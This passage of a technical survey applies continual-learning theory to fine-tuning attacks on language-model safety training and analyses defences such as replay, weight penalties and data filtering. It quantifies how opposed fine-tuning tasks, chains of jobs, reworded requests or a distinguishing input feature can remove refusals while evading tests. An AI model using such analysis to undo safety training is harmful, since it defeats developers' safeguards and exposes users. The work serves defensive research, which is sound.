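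When the number of training steps is limited, the scale of the data matters. Along a direction in which the inputs have mean squared size $\lambda$, $s$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ close a share $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^s$ of the gap to the new task's solution. With ten steps of size 0.1, this is 65 per cent for $\lambda = 1$ and 10 per cent for $\lambda = 0.1$. A later task with large inputs therefore changes the weights more. Consistent with this, Ding, Ji and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Forgetting in Continual Learning with Linear Regression* that, with a single teacher, a limited number of steps and enough data, forgetting tends to increase when tasks with larger inputs come later. In the least-squares analysis of Li and colleagues, by contrast, later tasks with small inputs cause more forgetting, because the model trains on them until it has fitted their noise.

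### How strong a penalty to use when teachers vary

Karpel and colleagues study a penalty on weight changes when tasks have different teachers. Each task has random inputs, noisy targets and a teacher drawn at random around a mean teacher $\bar w$. At every step the model minimizes the loss on the current task plus $\lambda d\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2$, where $d$ is the number of weights. They calculate the expected squared distance from the final weights to the teachers, averaged over all the tasks so far, for large models with a fixed ratio $\alpha = n/d$ of examples to weights.

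Without a penalty, noise in the targets leaves an error that training on more tasks doesn't remove. With 30 examples per task and 50 weights, this error approaches 2.6 times the variance of the noise. A penalty averages out the noise over many tasks, but its strength $\lambda$ has to suit the length of the sequence. If all the tasks share a teacher and $\lambda$ is tuned to the number of tasks $T$, every additional task lowers the loss. If the teachers vary, the loss under any fixed $\lambda$ eventually rises as more tasks arrive. This is because the weights always lean towards the last few teachers, which make up a shrinking share of all the teachers.

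For inputs of variance 1, the best fixed strength for a long sequence is approximately

$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{2\alpha T}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{4\alpha T\|\bar w\|^2}{\sigma^2+(1+\alpha)V}\right)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $V$ the total variance of the teachers. If $\alpha = 0.6$ and the other three quantities are 1, this gives about 27 for 100 tasks and 176 for 1,000 tasks. The practical recipe in the paper is simpler: find the best strength on a short sequence and scale it up in proportion to $T$. In this example the recipe would overshoot by about half, but the quantities inside the logarithm are rarely known in practice.

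If the teachers are identical and the targets contain no noise, the best penalty strength shrinks to zero. Levinstein and colleagues' fixed penalty instead grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks. The results differ because that penalty is designed for the worst collection of compatible tasks, while Karpel and colleagues average over random inputs, for which plain training already works well.

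They tested the formula on digit images with randomly flipped labels, using both a linear model and a network with one hidden layer. The best strength grew roughly like $T/\ln T$ in both cases, but its exact value differed from the prediction. Removing the correlations between pixels eliminated most of the difference.

The teachers in this theory vary at random, and nobody chooses them to do harm. Suppose the weights have settled at a mean teacher of length 1 and one task with the opposite teacher arrives. Without a penalty, the expected squared distance from the old teacher rises from 0 to 2.4. With the penalty of 27 from the example above, it rises only to about 0.005. But the same penalty leaves about 96 per cent of the squared distance to the new teacher, so the model would also learn almost nothing from a customer's legitimate task. An opponent can get around the penalty by submitting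 many tasks, because the weights follow a running average of the teachers. After a hundred opposing tasks, the weights have moved, on average, about 88 per cent of the way to the opposite teacher.

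## From linear models to neural networks

The theorems above assume a model whose predictions are linear in its weights. Neural networks generally aren't, but a very wide network stays close to linear throughout training. This is why Evron and colleagues could claim that linear results also apply in the NTK regime.

### A wide network as a linear model

Let $f(x;w)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, and let $w_0$ be the weights before training. To first order,

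$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \phi(x)^\top (w-w_0), \qquad \phi(x) = \nabla_w f(x;w_0).$$

The gradient $\phi(x)$ has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the output on $x$ changes with that weight. In a wide network, many weights contribute to each output, so each weight needs to change only slightly during training, and the gradients hardly change. At infinite width they don't change at all, and $\phi(x)$ acts as a fixed list of features.

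The linear theory then applies with $\phi(x)$ in place of the input, $w-w_0$ in place of the weights and $y-f(x;w_0)$ in place of the target. How much two tasks interfere now depends on the principal angles between their gradients, which can differ from the angles between their raw inputs. Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units that square their inputs. Its output is $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_i a_i (w_i^\top x)^2/2$, where each $a_i$ is fixed at $+1$ or $-1$ and the vectors $w_i$ start at random. The inner product of two gradients is

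$$\frac1m\sum_i (w_i^\top x)(w_i^\top x')\,(x^\top x'),$$

which approaches $(x^\top x')^2$ as $m$ grows. The cosine between two gradients is therefore the square of the cosine between the inputs, so inputs at 45 degrees have gradients at 60 degrees. For two compatible tasks with one example each, the most damaging angle between the inputs is about 33 degrees instead of 45.

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, express training on a new task in terms of predictions. Without the small penalty that they add, their formula is

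$$f_t(x) = f_{t-1}(x) + \kappa(x,X_t)\,\kappa(X_t,X_t)^{-1}\big(y_t - f_{t-1}(X_t)\big),$$

where the kernel $\kappa(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ measures how similar two inputs are to the network. This is the projection step of the linear theory. If the new task has a single example $x'$, training changes the prediction on $x$ by the error on $x'$ times $\kappa(x,x')/\kappa(x',x')$.

### When overlap causes forgetting

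Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, derive an exact formula for forgetting in this regime. For two tasks, again without the penalty, it is

$$F_1 = \|\Sigma_1\, O\, z\|^2, \qquad O = V_1^\top V_2 .$$

The columns of $V_1$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span task 1's gradients, and the columns of $V_2$ do the same for task 2. $\Sigma_1$ holds the sizes of task 1's gradients along the columns of $V_1$, and $z$ is the weight change that task 2 causes, written in terms of the columns of $V_2$. $O$ is the NTK overlap matrix, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two spans. Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting grows as two tasks become more aligned.

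The formula agrees with the exact two-task result. With a single angle $\theta$ and a distance $a$ to $w^*$, the weight change has length $a\sin\theta$ and the overlap is $\cos\theta$, so their squared product is $a^2\cos^2\theta\sin^2\theta$. But the conclusion about alignment assumes that the size of $z$ does not depend on the overlap. For compatible tasks, more overlap leaves the model less to learn from task 2, and nothing at full overlap.

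Their upper bound does not show this because it multiplies the largest squared cosine by the full squared length of $z$, even when the overlap and the weight change lie in different directions. They do in Evron and colleagues' example, where task 2 contains all of task 1 and changes only weights that task 1 does not use.

When tasks conflict, however, Doan and colleagues' conclusion holds. Let each task have one example, with gradients of length 1 and a cosine $c$ between them. Task 1 has the target $y$, and task 2 has either the same target or $-y$. With the same target, the forgetting is $c^2(1-c)^2y^2$, as in the earlier calculation for a rotated input. With the opposite target, the model's error on task 2's example is $-(1+c)y$ instead of $(1-c)y$, so the forgetting is $c^2(1+c)^2y^2$. In units of $y^2$, the loss of a model that always predicts zero, the forgetting is:

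| Cosine between gradients | Same target | Opposite target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

With opposite targets, forgetting no longer peaks at a cosine of one half but grows all the way to full overlap.

A joint solution exists in every row except the last one for opposite targets, because a model can fit any two targets when the gradients point in different directions. The limit of one quarter for compatible tasks therefore applies even at a cosine of 0.9, but it permits this much forgetting because the squared distance from the weights after task 1 to the nearest joint solution is $19y^2$, a quarter of which is $4.75y^2$. In a wide network, requiring joint realizability excludes few pairs of tasks with different inputs, and the distance to the joint solution matters much more than whether one exists.

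### Training only in unused directions

If forgetting comes from weight changes along the old tasks' gradients, an algorithm can avoid it by never moving the weights in those directions. Farajtabar and colleagues proposed such a method, orthogonal gradient descent, in 2019. It stores the gradient $\phi(x)$ of each old training example and removes the part of every later update that lies in the span of the stored gradients.

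Bennani and colleagues prove that in the NTK regime the model's prediction on a stored example stays the same however many tasks follow. The prediction on $x$ changes by $\phi(x)^\top\Delta w$, which is zero for every permitted weight change $\Delta w$. The proof requires gradients to stay constant during training, and it covers only training examples whose gradients are stored. Storing the gradients of 1,000 examples for a model with a million weights takes a billion numbers. The method didn't scale to large networks, so they used smaller ones for their experiments on photographs.

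If a later task reuses the stored inputs with reversed answers, no permitted update changes those answers, so the model can't learn the task. Slightly different inputs can get around this protection. In the example with a cosine of 0.9 and opposite targets, the model keeps its answer $y$ on the stored input and still learns $-y$ on the new one. The weights have to move $4.4y$, compared with $1.9y$ without the protection, which may disturb the model's answers on other inputs. A protected model could go on refusing the exact requests in its safety data while complying with reworded versions.

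Real networks have finite width, so their gradients drift during training. To see how much this matters, Bennani and colleagues compared the method with a variant that recomputes the stored gradients after every task. They measured average forgetting, in percentage points of accuracy, over sequences of 10 to 20 tasks:

| Tasks | Weights per example | Stored gradients | Recomputed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
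| Shuffled digits | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Bird photographs | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing helped a lot on the two sets of digit tasks, where the networks had few weights per example. It made no real difference on the photographs, so drifting gradients were probably not the main cause of forgetting there. The model still lost 13 points with over a thousand weights per example. The guarantee does not cover examples whose gradients are not in memory, but those examples still count towards average forgetting.

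Some related methods store the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output. Doan and colleagues point out that the loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the error, so it is close to zero for examples the model fits well. Those examples get little protection until the model starts to forget them.

### Plain gradient descent on separated tasks

Neither paper gives a numerical rate for ordinary training without stored gradients. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, derive one for the squaring network described above. Each of their $K$ tasks is an XOR-cluster problem with two perpendicular directions. Inputs near either end of one direction have the label $+1$, and inputs near either end of the other have the label $-1$. No linear rule on the raw inputs can separate the labels, but the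 squaring network can because it treats an input and its negative alike. Directions from different tasks are also perpendicular, and the noise around each cluster is small.

Let the inputs have $d$ features, let each task have $n$ examples, and let $s$ be the number of gradient steps per task times the step size. Up to logarithmic factors, the rise in training loss on task $k$ after all $K$ tasks is at most of order

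$$\frac{s\sqrt{K-k}}{d\sqrt n} + \frac{s\sqrt{K-k}}{d^2\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)} + \frac{s^2K^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

A large dataset shrinks the first term and a wide network shrinks the last, but the middle term remains even with unlimited data and width, because noise in task $k$'s examples overlaps slightly with the later tasks' directions.

The theorem takes $s$ of order $d^2$, $n$ of order $d^2K$ and a width of at least order $d^8K^4$. Forgetting then vanishes as $d$ grows, but only at a logarithmic rate. For three tasks with ten features each, the required width is about eight billion hidden units, ignoring constants and logarithms. Taheri and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 units in their experiments. Wider networks forgot less, though going from 1,000 to 10,000 units made almost no difference. The theorem shows that plain training can avoid forgetting under these conditions, but such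 networks seem to need far less width than it assumes.

One prediction is less obvious: more data in the later tasks reduces forgetting of the earlier ones. Training on task $j$ changes the network in proportion to

$$A_j = \frac1n\sum_i y_i\,x_i x_i^\top .$$

Noise appears equally in examples with either label, so with many examples it cancels out of this average, leaving the cluster directions of task $j$, which are perpendicular to those of task $k$. With few examples the noise cancels incompletely, and the remaining noise disturbs the old task. Taheri and colleagues confirmed the trend by training a network on 50 examples of handwritten 0s and 1s and then on 2s and 3s. The network generally forgot less when the second set was larger.

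This benefit depends on the tasks being separate. If a later task uses the same clusters with reversed labels, its $A_j$ is $-A_k$, and more data only make the reversal more precise. To first order, an equal amount of training on the reversed task would return the network's predictions to their values before task $k$.

Taheri and colleagues also bound forgetting on new examples. When the network is wide enough, the additional error on them is at most of order $s/n$, so the same choice of $s$, $n$ and $m$ keeps it small. In their setting, a penalty on weight changes does not improve these rates. The loss has a constant slope over the relevant range, and training with the penalty is exactly equivalent to training with a smaller step size. For example, 1,000 steps with a penalty that pulls the weights back by 1 per cent of their displacement at each step give the same result as plain training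 with a tenth of the step size.

Longer training increased forgetting too. Raising the number of steps per task from 2,000 to 4,000 lowered the network's loss on the first task right after learning it but increased that loss after all six tasks. Taheri and colleagues summarize a related dispute over whether wider networks forget less. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that they always do, and Wenger and colleagues replied that the advantage disappears if training continues to convergence. Like Graldi and colleagues, Taheri and colleagues find that width helps in the NTK regime, provided training stops early enough for the weights to stay near their starting values.

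### Shared inputs and shared rules

In the table of one-example tasks, the same overlap between inputs can go with almost no forgetting or with severe forgetting. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, therefore measure task similarity with quantities that depend on both the inputs and the answers. When the layers are very wide and all tasks share one readout, a simplified version of their theory treats the hidden layers as fixed and lets only the readout learn. Each task has a rule vector, which is the readout that the network would learn from that task alone. The loss on task 1 after task 2, divided by the loss of a model that always predicts zero, is

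$$F = 2\,(\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}} - \gamma_{\mathrm{rule}}).$$

$\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}}$ measures how much of the rule vectors lies in feature directions that both tasks use, and $\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}}$ measures how closely the two rules agree in those directions. Two tasks conflict when they use the same features differently.

For tasks with one example each, $\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}} = (c^2+c^4)/2$ and $\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}} = \pm c^3$, and the formula reproduces the table exactly. A task with the same inputs and reversed answers has $\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}} = 1$ and $\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}} = -1$, so the forgetting is 4.

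Shan and colleagues tested the formula on tasks made from photographs with randomly assigned labels. They varied the fraction of photographs that the tasks shared and the fraction of those whose labels changed sign. The formula predicted forgetting accurately, while the overlap between the tasks' inputs alone had no effect on forgetting. They flipped at most half of the shared labels, so they did not test a fully reversed task.

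Over longer sequences, forgetting of the first task levelled off. Some sequences caused equally little forgetting after the second task but different amounts later. Forgetting rose quickly and soon levelled off when the tasks relied on similar features, but accumulated for longer when they relied on different ones. Among networks with one to nine hidden layers, deeper networks forgot less after one further task, but their forgetting accumulated over more tasks, so the final level changed little with depth.

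When each task has its own readout and more examples than a hidden layer has units, a new readout can't fit the data using fixed features, so the hidden layers have to change. Shan and colleagues analyse this case for two tasks and one hidden layer, with a very strong penalty on changes to the hidden weights. They find an abrupt transition that is absent from the linear theory. Let $\alpha$ be the number of examples per task divided by the number of units. For $\alpha$ between 1 and a critical value $\alpha_c$, the network remembers task 1 perfectly and fits task 2's training data, but its error on new examples of task 2 grows without limit. Above $\alpha_c$, it learns task 2 properly and forgets some of task 1.

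The critical value is $1/\gamma_{\mathrm{sim}}^2$, where $\gamma_{\mathrm{sim}}$ is an overall similarity between $-1$ and 1. The critical value is about 1.4 for a similarity of 0.84 and 3.7 for 0.52. If the second task reverses the rule on the same inputs, the similarity is $-1$. For any negative similarity, the theory predicts that the network never starts to generalize on the new task. A language model would not get this protection because it has no separate readout for each task.

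### A small set of safety-critical directions

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) formalize and then argue against the intuition that fine-tuning on an unrelated task should rarely affect a model's safety if that safety depends on only a few directions in its weight space.

They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to the desired answers, and assume that the developer's model already gives every desired answer the right probability. If fine-tuning then changes the weights by $\Delta$, the loss of safety is approximately $\frac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts respond to weight changes in each direction.

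If fine-tuning moves the $p$ weights by a length $\eta$ in a random direction, the expected loss of safety is $\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/(2p)$. When only $q$ directions affect safety, about $q/p$ of the update's squared length falls on them. With 1,000 sensitive directions among a billion weights, a random update does on average a millionth of the damage of an equally long update confined to those directions.

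This prediction conflicts with experiments in which harmless fine-tuning quickly weakens refusals. Springer and colleagues' explanation is that training does not move in a random direction, or even in a straight line. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of that loss. After training for a short time $t$ with very small steps, the weights have moved by

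$$-t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3).$$

Even if $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, $Hg$ may have one.

They state three conditions under which this happens. Low-rank sensitivity means that nearly all of $F$ is concentrated in a few directions, each with at least a minimum sensitivity. Initial orthogonality means that the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions at the start. Curvature coupling means that $Hg$ has a component in them whose size, weighted by $F$, is at least $\gamma$. Under these conditions the weights drift into the sensitive directions, and the drift, weighted by $F$, grows like $\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2$. The loss of safety is half the square of this weighted drift, or about $\gamma^2t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. This could explain why safety sometimes appears stable for a while and then fails quickly.

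A linear model with three weights shows how the drift arises. The old task needs the third weight to be zero and ignores the other two. All the weights start at zero, the best weights for the new task are $w^* = (1,1,0)$, and its loss is $\frac12(w-w^*)^\top H(w-w^*)$ with

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0.5\\0&1&-0.5\\0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the start, the errors in the first two weights push the third weight equally hard in opposite directions, so it does not move. But the first weight learns about twice as fast as the second, so its push weakens sooner and the third weight starts to drift, by about $0.25t^2$. All three conditions hold, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Doubling the time from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies the old task's loss by 15.6, and doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies it by 12.3.

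The drift in this example reaches a maximum of about 0.09 near $t = 1.8$ and then returns to zero, because the tasks share a solution and the new task's data determine all three weights. The quartic law therefore describes only the beginning of training, and the three conditions do not make the damage permanent. The conditions can also hold in the NTK regime, because the curvature comes from the loss and is present even in a linear model trained on squared error. A first-order account of the training path fails here, but the linear theorems concern the end of the path, where the limit of one quarter still holds for compatible tasks.

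### Gaps in the quartic law

Springer and colleagues' proof has a gap. They bound the loss of safety from below by a term of order $t^4$ minus an error term of order $t^3$. For short times the error term is larger, so the bound is negative and doesn't show that any safety is lost. The error term disappears if the loss of safety is exactly quadratic in the weights, as in the example with three weights.

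The conclusion does not hold in general. Suppose that a model's safety depends on $v + au^2$, where $v$ is a sensitive weight and $u$ a harmless one, and that fine-tuning moves $u$ by about $t$ and $v$ by about $-\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2$. If $a = \gamma/2$, the two effects cancel and the loss of safety grows much more slowly than $t^4$, even though all three conditions hold at the start. To be correct, the law would need a further assumption that excludes such cancellation.

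The initial gradient is also only approximately orthogonal to the sensitive directions. If it has a small component along them, the bound on the drift is uninformative until the curvature term exceeds that component. The sensitive directions can rotate during training, and an appendix extends the result to this case only when the coupling is stronger than the effect of the rotation.

The paper overstates its case when it describes the effect as invisible to all existing defences, including those that project updates away from sensitive directions. A defence that projects every update, as orthogonal gradient descent does, keeps the weights from moving in the directions it has stored, however curved the loss is. Such a defence can still fail because the sensitive directions change during training, a problem that Bennani and colleagues addressed by recomputing the stored gradients.

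The experiments support only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ for two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, from 100 safe answers, and found that a few directions dominated. The small sample may explain some of this concentration, since 100 gradient vectors span at most 100 directions. They fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, from harmless to openly harmful, and measured how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was larger for most of the dangerous datasets than for the harmless ones. With LoRA, which trains only a small low-rank addition to the weights, the overlap did not clearly track harm.

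The overlap score uses the weight change after training, so it tests whether harmful fine-tuning moves weights in sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature coupling $\gamma$, which they say takes too much computation, or test whether the loss of safety grows as $t^4$. They report that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but Llama scored 1.10 on their five-point harmfulness scale after two harmless LoRA runs, against 1.11 before fine-tuning.

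The quartic law covers fine-tuning tasks that start out unrelated to safety. If a task's initial gradient has a component in the sensitive directions, the weights move along them immediately, and the loss of safety grows as $t^2$. Doubling the training time then multiplies the loss by only 4, but the loss is much larger early on. With an initial component of 0.5 and a coupling $\gamma$ of 0.5, both weighted by $F$, the direct effect at $t = 0.1$ is 400 times as large as the curvature effect. Springer and colleagues regard this as the simpler case. It applies when someone trains a model directly on harmful requests with compliant answers.

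## What a task directly opposed to safety training does in these models

The linear theory can also show how much a hostile fine-tuning task damages safety training. Suppose task 1 is the developer's safety data and a customer chooses task 2. The inputs $X$ of task 1 represent harmful requests. The model outputs a score for each request rather than text, with positive scores for refusing and negative scores for complying.

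The calculations in this section are this reference's own. They use the projection rule and the scaling of Evron and colleagues but drop the assumption of joint realizability. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues write that this assumption excludes "cases where forgetting previous tasks is beneficial, as new tasks may directly contradict them". Those cases include a hostile customer who wants the model to forget its safety data.

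### The worst next task

Let the safety targets $y$ have length 1. An untrained model scores every request 0 and has a loss of 1, and safety training brings the loss to zero. The opposed task has the same inputs and the targets $-y$. A model that fits it outputs $-y$ where the developer wanted $y$, so the loss on the safety data is

$$L_{\text{old}} = \|-y-y\|^2 = 4 .$$

This is four times the loss of a model with no safety training. The result holds for any number of weights or examples, and the model need not be linear. If the customer trains on the targets $-cy$, the loss is $(1+c)^2$, which is 2.25 for $c = 0.5$ and 16 for $c = 3$.

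No other single task raises the loss on task 1 more under the same scaling, which limits inputs to size 1 and gives every task a solution of length at most 1. Training on task 2 moves the weights to the nearest solution of that task. The weights after task 1 and some solution of task 2 both have length at most 1, so the move has length at most 2. The loss on task 1 is at most the square of this length, and therefore at most 4.

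For a compatible task, where one weight vector of length at most 1 fits both datasets, the damage is at most one quarter. Without that condition, the maximum damage is sixteen times as large.

A longer sequence of contradictory tasks can raise the loss even further. Let task 1 have the input $(1,0)$ and the target 1. The opposed task moves the weights from $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$. A third task with the input $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the target −1 then moves them to $(-1.25,-0.43)$, which raises the loss on task 1 to 5.06. Compatible tasks can never raise the loss above 1, but with contradictory tasks the weights can keep growing, and the loss has no upper bound.

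The theory starts from zero weights, but a language model is pretrained on general text before safety training. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes safety alignment as a transition of the weights from an unaligned to an aligned state. If the pretrained model complies with every harmful request, its scores on those requests are $-y$. Safety training changes the scores to $y$ with the smallest possible weight change, and the opposed task reverses that change, so the model ends with exactly its pretrained weights. Its outputs on inputs perpendicular to the harmful requests never change. In the linear model, a customer can therefore remove the refusals without damaging unrelated abilities. The previous section estimated that only a tiny share of a random update falls on safety-critical directions, but that estimate doesn't apply here because the whole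 update reverses the safety training.

### No weights can satisfy both tasks

A developer might hope for a better training method that learns the customer's task and keeps the refusals. For an opposed task, no such method exists. Let $f$ be the model's outputs on the shared inputs. The losses are $L_{\text{old}} = \|f-y\|^2$ and $L_{\text{new}} = \|f+y\|^2$. The points $y$ and $-y$ are a distance of 2 apart, and a route through $f$ can't be shorter than the direct one, so

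$$\sqrt{L_{\text{old}}}+\sqrt{L_{\text{new}}} \ge 2 .$$

The two sides are equal when $f$ lies on the straight line between $y$ and $-y$. The inequality gives the smallest loss on the customer's task for each loss on the safety data:

| Loss on the safety data | Smallest possible loss on the opposed task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

If the customer's targets are $-cy$, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes $1+c$. If the customer reverses only some of the safety examples, the inequality applies to those examples. For instance, suppose the targets in a safety dataset are all 1 or −1. A model that fits reversed answers for a tenth of the dataset has an average loss of at least 0.4 on the whole dataset, compared with 1 for an untrained model.

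The proof uses only the model's outputs, so it holds for any network with any weights, whatever the training method and however much old data the developer stores. This is a stronger obstacle than the hard pair of tasks that Li and colleagues construct. A single penalty strength can't handle that pair, but training on both datasets together can.

*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) proves that a penalty based on Fisher information completely prevents forgetting when linear tasks are compatible, because the penalty replaces the old data. When the new task is opposed to the old one, the same penalty only leads to the midpoint between the two sets of answers, where the model gives every harmful request a score of 0.

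### Replay and weight penalties

Replay means mixing data from earlier tasks into later training. Let the safety data have weight $\alpha$ in the mixture and the customer's data weight $1-\alpha$. Training minimizes

$$\alpha\|f-y\|^2+(1-\alpha)\|f+y\|^2 ,$$

and the minimum is at $f = (2\alpha-1)y$. The loss on the safety data is therefore $4(1-\alpha)^2$, and the loss on the opposed task is $4\alpha^2$. The square roots of these losses add up to exactly 2, so replay does as well as any method can, and the developer only chooses where on the line between the two tasks the model ends up.

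*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds a replay loss with strength $\lambda$ to the loss on the new task, which is equivalent to $\alpha = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The paper trains a small language model on addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition of three-digit numbers, one after another. Ordinary training destroyed the model's accuracy on earlier tasks, while replaying examples generated by the model itself eliminated the forgetting. The paper concludes that learning a new task need not cause forgetting as long as the loss includes past data. This is correct for tasks like these, which a single model can do all of, but it can't be true for opposed tasks.

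A weight penalty leads to the same trade-off. Under the penalty of Levinstein and colleagues, with strength $\lambda$ and perpendicular inputs of length 1, the model moves a share $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the way from $y$ to $-y$, which leaves a loss of

$$L_{\text{old}} = \frac{4}{(1+\lambda)^2}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = \frac{4\lambda^2}{(1+\lambda)^2} .$$

Stopping training early also moves the model only part of the way. Levinstein and colleagues show that training with a penalty or with a limited number of steps is equivalent to taking gradient steps on a modified loss, even when the tasks contradict one another. Their $1/k$ and $\ln k/k$ rates assume that one solution fits every task, so they don't apply to contradictory tasks. The next table shows settings of the three methods that give the same result.

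| Share of the way moved | Replay weight $\alpha$ | Penalty $\lambda$ | Steps of size 0.1 | Loss on the safety data | Loss on the opposed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 0 | unlimited | 4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | about 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| 1/100 | 0.99 | 99 | none | 0.0004 | 3.92 |

Each method protects the safety data only to the extent that the model fails to learn the customer's task. The developer wants this result when the customer is hostile.

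Honest customers, however, are better off with replay. Suppose their task has one input of length 1, perpendicular to the safety inputs, and a target of 1. With replay, the model fits this example exactly at any $\alpha$ below 1, because a joint solution exists. With a penalty of $\lambda = 9$, the model moves only a tenth of the way to the target and keeps 81 per cent of its initial loss on the task. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) similarly criticizes Lisa, a defence for language models that penalizes movement of the weights, arguing that such constraints are too coarse and limit how well the model adapts to the new task. The paper's own method instead keeps the model's confidence on certain safety-related tokens (units of text) close to that of the original model.

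As before, a customer can overcome a penalty by submitting several opposed jobs in a row. With $\lambda = 9$, the loss on the safety data is 0.04 after one job but 1.70 after ten if each job starts from the previous job's weights and penalizes the distance to them. The same happens with replay at $\alpha = 0.9$ if the provider generates the replay data from the customer's latest model before every job. Replaying the original safety data, or penalizing the distance to the original safety-trained weights, keeps the loss at 0.04 after any number of jobs.

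The developer can also replay the safety data after the customer's task instead of during it. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) derives exact formulas for the expected forgetting under both schedules in overparameterized linear regression, and suggests revisiting old tasks afterwards when they are very different from the new one. For opposed tasks, training on the safety data to convergence afterwards restores the exact weights the model had before the customer's task, so the customer receives the original model.

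### What carries over to language models

Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. Suppose that the safety data pair a harmful request with a refusal and that the customer's data pair it with a compliant answer. The probabilities of the two answers can't add up to more than 1, so

$$e^{-L_{\text{old}}}+e^{-L_{\text{new}}} \le 1 .$$

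The impossibility therefore holds for language models too, but the figure of 4 does not. If the loss on the customer's answer is 0.1, the loss on the refusal is at least 2.35, and it grows without limit as the loss on the answer goes to zero. The damage a user sees is still limited, because the refusal rate can't fall below zero.

Cross-entropy also changes the effect of replay, since the best compromise now gives the refusal a probability of exactly $\alpha$. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, it refuses half of harmful requests with equal weights and complies with one in ten at $\alpha = 0.9$. If it always gives the more probable answer, it refuses every harmful request when $\alpha$ is above one half and none when $\alpha$ is below. So the same fine-tuned model can look safe or unsafe depending on how a tester generates its answers.

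The inequality applies only when no input feature distinguishes the two tasks. Suppose that the inputs have a second feature, which is 0 in the safety data and $b$ in the customer's data. Task 1 then has the input $(1,0)$ and the target 1, and task 2 has the input $(1,b)$ and the target −1. If $b \neq 0$, the weights $(1,-2/b)$ fit both tasks, and training with replay brings both losses to zero. Ordinary training fits task 2 exactly and leaves a loss of $4/(1+b^2)^2$ on task 1, which is 4 when $b = 0$, 1 when $b = 1$ and 0.04 when $b = 3$.

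Such a feature helps a customer with a legitimate need for different answers, such as a moderation company that wants the model to classify abusive messages rather than refuse to discuss them. It doesn't stop a hostile customer, because the model still complies whenever the feature is present, even though a test on the developer's original requests shows almost no loss of safety.

A provider who runs the fine-tuning can also filter the data, but how well this works depends on how similar the harmful requests are. Suppose 100 requests have inputs of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with one another, and a model gives each a score of 1, meaning it refuses. A customer submits all 100 with reversed answers, and a filter removes 99 of them. Training on the remaining one lowers its score by 2, to −1, and every other score by 1.6, to −0.6, so the model complies with all 100. The average loss on the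 original refusals is 2.57, compared with 4 without the filter. With a cosine of 0.1, the other scores would fall only to 0.8, and the model would still refuse those requests.

In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel (2026) adjusts the restriction on weight updates during training, based on a continuous estimate of how risky the model has become. The estimate comes from either a judge that rates safety or a predictor that reads the model's internal activations. In experiments on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method preserved safety and kept performance on the customer's task competitive. Goel concludes that the trade-off between safety and usefulness "is not fundamental, but rather an artifact of non-adaptive training objectives".

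This doesn't contradict the inequality if usefulness means performance on tasks that are compatible with refusing harmful requests. An adaptive method can let the model fully fit honest data and barely fit harmful data, which no fixed $\lambda$ can do. It would still have to leave a task opposed to safety training unlearned.

All these defences require the developer to control the training. Someone who downloads a model's weights can train on the opposed task without replay, penalties or filters. The developer then controls only the starting point, and in the linear model the final loss on the safety data is 4 from any starting point. A better starting point could at most slow the training.

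*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) finds fundamental limits on defences that slow convergence and presents cryptographic methods and architectural changes as more promising. In the linear model, shrinking the features that represent harmful requests to a tenth of their size would make gradient descent take a hundred times as many steps at the same step size. Training would still end in the same place, and whoever runs it also sets the step size.

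### Guarantees for every later task

The defences above limit the damage from an opposed task only if the provider chooses the right settings and the data fit the model. Another approach gives a guarantee for every possible later dataset. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calls an update method $\delta$-safe if the updated model's expected error on the old task is at most $\delta$ whatever dataset the method receives.

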